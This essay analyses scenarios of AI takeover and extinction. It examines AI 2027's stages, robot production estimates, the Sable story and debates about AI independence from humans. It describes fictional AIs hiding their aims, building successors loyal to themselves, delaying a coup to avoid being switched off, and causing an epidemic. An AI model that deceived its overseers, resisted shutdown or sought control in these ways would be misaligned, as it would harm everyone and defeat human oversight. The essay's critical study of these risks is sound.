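The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that conquerors seldom kill everybody. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people. An AI that gained control in this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

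The general point is right, and it matters for understanding takeover rather than extinction, but the example leaves out a lot. By the time of the bombing, a German army had been fighting its way through the Netherlands for four days, and it could bomb other Dutch cities and then occupy them. An AI would need an equivalent of that army. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. A reader of its article still asked for a concrete strategy, and the reply mostly described what an AI could do once it was in control.

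An AI would need fewer of the things on RAND's list to take control than to cause extinction. It would not need extinction as an objective, because almost any goal that people might interfere with would give it a reason to seek power. It also would not need to survive without people if they kept working for it. It would still need to be persuasive and to have some control over physical systems, perhaps through the people who operate them.

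### The stages of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* gives a much more detailed account. In its "race" ending, an invented American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. Kokotajlo and colleagues give enough detail for a reader to put the four questions to each stage:

| Stage | What must be true | A quantity to check | Who could stop it | Fallback |
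|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 (October 2027) | The evidence against it stays circumstantial | A committee vote of 6–4 | The committee | None; the scenario's other ending begins here |
| Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 (November 2027) | Weaker AIs can't prove what it is doing | 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed | The safety team | Claim the work is too complicated to explain |
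| The successor, Agent-5, wins officials' trust (from December 2027) | Its advice is excellent | The number of officials who rely on it | Anyone who can switch it off | Wait, and trade favours |
| It directs the building of robots and factories (2028) | Governments waive their rules | A million robots a month by December | Regulators, courts, voters | Buy from the human economy |
| It makes a secret deal with China's AI (2029) | Each AI can trust the terms | All the chips running the old models | Inspectors | Fight the other AI |
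| The merged AI kills nearly everyone (2030) | It can do without people | Robots able to maintain everything | Almost nobody by then | Hunt the survivors |

The third stage is better argued than critics sometimes allow. AI 2027 says its story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because Agent-5 really does give good advice and officials already want to believe that it is safe. The paper doesn't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off.

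In the AI 2027 scenario, the American committee is jubilant at the prospect of a decisive lead over China, and other countries stand by. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* argues that great powers fear anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, and that other countries would not stand by. The reviewer finds the story less frightening because the bad outcome requires leaders to act irresponsibly.

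In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains why we might expect them to press on. If a country that hands its industry over to superintelligence grows at 50 per cent a year and a cautious one grows at 25 per cent, the cautious one can't delay for long without falling far behind. If the two economies start out equal, the faster one is 73 per cent larger after three years, a gap that would tempt any government to press on. Still, in the scenario China offers major concessions in return for a pause and the President turns them down, so the outcome depends heavily on one person's decision. The committee's vote is just as fragile, since it would have been tied if a single member had changed sides.

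### A million robots a month

The robots are the easiest part of the scenario to check, once someone has decided what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners. That is already well over a million a month. *AI 2027* needs machines that can build factories, and the nearest existing kind is the humanoid robot. If all the scenario's robots were humanoids, its figure would compare with Denain and Rivière's like this:

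| | Humanoid robots a year |
|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | 16,000 |
| Rate at the end of 2027, if growth slows somewhat | 200,000 |
| *AI 2027*, rate at the end of 2028 | 12 million |
| Rate at the end of 2030 after a huge jump in demand: clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million |
| The same: plausible | 5–10 million |
| The same: only if things go unusually well | Over 15 million |

Production would have to grow sixty-fold in 2028 to reach the scenario's figure. None of the wartime industries that Denain and Rivière examined grew more than fivefold in a year. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The scenario's special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules, appear around the middle of 2028, so few of their factories could be finished by December.

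Parts are another limit. A humanoid robot needs about six planetary gearboxes for its heavier joints, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Twelve million robots would need 72 million gearboxes. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand that much, but that it would take until 2030.

Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and it leaves out robots that build other robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume superintelligent management, so the comparison can't refute them, but it does show how much superintelligence would have to contribute. Alexander defends the faster pace by pointing to Willow Run, the American bomber plant that was producing an aircraft an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. If officials in the 1940s could do that in three years, he argues, a superintelligence could do it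 in one. He admits he is sceptical of this but defers to his co-authors' research.

*How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay by Todd that Alexander recommends, estimates robot production from the weight of the cars the world makes. The world makes 90 million cars a year, at about 1,500 kg each, and half that weight would be enough for about 840 million robots of 80 kg. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. He suspected that he had biases in both directions and decided to "just hand-wave and hope it cancels out", which is honest in a forum comment but leaves the number unsupported. Others pointed out that a robot has far more motors and joints than a car of the same weight, and that batteries for a billion robots a year might take ten times the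 world's lithium production.

One commenter also raised repairs, calculating that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times as far as the average American car, and would need correspondingly more repairs. Todd expected robot repair shops to become as common as garages. Kokotajlo thought early robots might wear out after a year and still be worth building. But if production stayed at a million a month and each robot lasted a year, there would never be more than 12 million working robots, because after the first year each new one would replace one that had broken.

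The zones must therefore keep growing. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and sooner if it traded with people. They note that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but it doesn't make its own presses, steel or computer chips, so the comparison is generous. If output doubled once a year from a million robots a month, the zones would have made about 32 million by the middle of 2030, roughly one for every hundred workers in the world today. If it doubled every three months, they would have made about 270 million. The scenario's economy fills large parts of the ocean by 2030, which requires something closer to the second figure.

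The takeover could still succeed if the robots came several years late, because Agent-5 has no deadline, unlike the brigade at Hallow, which had to finish before dawn. Kokotajlo and colleagues think people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the zones exist. While the AI waits, though, someone might discover its plans. If people had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding out in time to stop it, it would have a 64 per cent chance of lasting two years undiscovered but only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten. If people instead become more dependent and less suspicious every year, as they do in the scenario, waiting adds very little risk for the AI. The critics' calculations about factories therefore matter most if discovery remains possible.

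An AI also may not need to build its own robots. RAND has warned that if millions of robots are already in use, a software update could be enough to give a hostile AI control of them.

### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which hides its aims from the company that made it, gets copies of itself running elsewhere, and acquires money and human helpers. It then causes an epidemic. The survivors rely on AI to find treatments and on robots to replace the workers they have lost, until Sable no longer needs humans.

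The story is meant to make the ending easier to imagine, not to forecast events. Its authors expect a real takeover to go differently, probably by means that nobody today would think of, and their argument doesn't depend on any of the story's steps.

Even so, a planner can learn something from the order of events. In *AI 2027*, the killing comes only after the robots are in place. Sable, by contrast, attacks while it still depends on people, so the epidemic has to do enough damage to make them turn to AI for help, but not so much that the power stations and chip factories stop. An AI that misjudged this could destroy what it depends on. In the story, Sable is good at such judgements, an assumption readers can examine separately from the rest.

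### Whether a stronger player needs a script

Yudkowsky and Soares believe they can predict that an AI would win without predicting its moves. People who share this view often compare it with playing chess against a computer. You can't say which moves the program will make, because if you could, you would play as well as it does, but you can be confident that you will lose. On this view, a critic who defeats one written plan has shown only that a better player would choose another. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same comparison, but wrote out the steps anyway because they thought their project would lose much of its value if they simply declared that the AI would find a way.

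Chess leaves out nearly everything Clausewitz meant by friction. Both players see the whole board, and the pieces never break down or wait for fuel. The players also start with equal forces. A chess program that begins without its queen can lose to a strong human player, so greater skill wins only if the more skilled side has enough forces. The German army could beat Soviet divisions in 1941, but it lost the war to an enemy that kept raising more. We also know from many thousands of games that chess programs beat people, and we have no such record for superintelligence.

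But the chess argument has some force against multiplying the chances of a scripted plan's steps and declaring the result negligible. As the arithmetic of fallbacks showed, a planner who notices a failure and can try something else does much better than the multiplication suggests. An AI might notice sooner than people and have more alternatives. Whether it can try again depends on the failure. If a supplier turns it down, it can find another supplier. If it attacks openly and fails, people will know it is hostile and may switch it off.

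A fairer test is to look for what every route to takeover requires. RAND attempted such a list with its four capabilities. An AI can find a way to do without a particular factory, but it always needs electricity, working chips, and someone or something to repair the machines.

### Friction on both sides

Some kinds of friction would affect an AI much less than they affect an army. An army consists of individuals who can each cause a delay, whereas the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in *AI 2027* share one memory and the same aims. They don't tire or panic, and a new copy needs no training. But copies also make the same mistakes, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI manager did with the onion contract.

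Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a job. Suppose converting a factory takes ten months, four for design and paperwork and six for installing machines. An AI that does the design and paperwork fifty times as fast reduces the total to just over six months. Inference Magazine's reviewer makes a similar argument about AI research, which he thinks is limited mainly by experiments, some of which run for weeks. He guesses that superhuman programmers would make it 1.2 to 3 times as fast, compared with five times in the scenario. Alexander replies that better researchers also get more out of the same computers, and that such gains build on each other.

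The biggest source of friction for an AI may be its dependence on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if everyone died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years.

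Lee's reasons are practical. He wrote six years ago that delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't. He points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of a job, that person has to be in Chile. Chip factories also rely on a lot of knowledge that their workers have never written down. He thinks that if those workers all vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the machines, even with the textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks it might develop a quite different technology, perhaps based on biology, that doesn't need humanoid robots.

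Lee's examples show how hard it would be to replace people, but an AI could take control and leave them in their jobs. He accepts that an AI could run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. Agent-5 directs its construction workers in much the same way, through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo described a similar stage to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, in which an AI coaches unskilled workers by phone. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts a phase of human labour under AI direction, before the limits on how efficiently people can work create demand for robots.

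Cotra proposes tracking how many people an AI population needs to sustain itself. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions, though nobody has yet counted properly. With that many, a takeover would need the cooperation of something like a whole country. With a few hundred, she points out, an AI could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen to join it.

The defenders would face friction too, and most would work through ordinary institutions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players needed to find out who was behind the attack because the international response depended on it. In *AI 2027*, the safety team's warnings arrive among many other urgent memos. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments to prepare emergency procedures for cases in which human oversight fails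 to constrain an AI. Suppose that stopping an AI takes five independent steps: noticing it, agreeing on what it is, finding someone with the authority to act, reaching every copy, and keeping it off. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the defenders succeed about a third of the time. Dismissing a takeover because so much could go wrong for the AI is therefore premature without the same calculation for the defenders.

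### A hundred routes and one condition

Suppose there are a hundred routes to a takeover, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working. A critic would be right to expect any one of them to fail, but the chance that at least one would work is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). RAND's three researchers examined three routes, and an AI more capable than they are might think of others. Failing to write a workable plan is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the people who tried were few or didn't expect to succeed.

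But the routes are unlikely to be independent. If all hundred need an AI that can hide its aims from everyone who tests it, and the chance of that is only 10 per cent, then the chance that any of them leads to a takeover can't exceed 10 per cent. Evidence that a shared condition won't be met can therefore make all the routes less likely at once, which refuting a single story can't do.

A plan that holds together shows that something is possible, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast, because a story with dates and quantities is easier to believe than a bare claim. RAND's figure for greenhouse gases came from a team that doubted the whole idea. The figure gives governments a reason to watch the factories that could make these gases, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to try.
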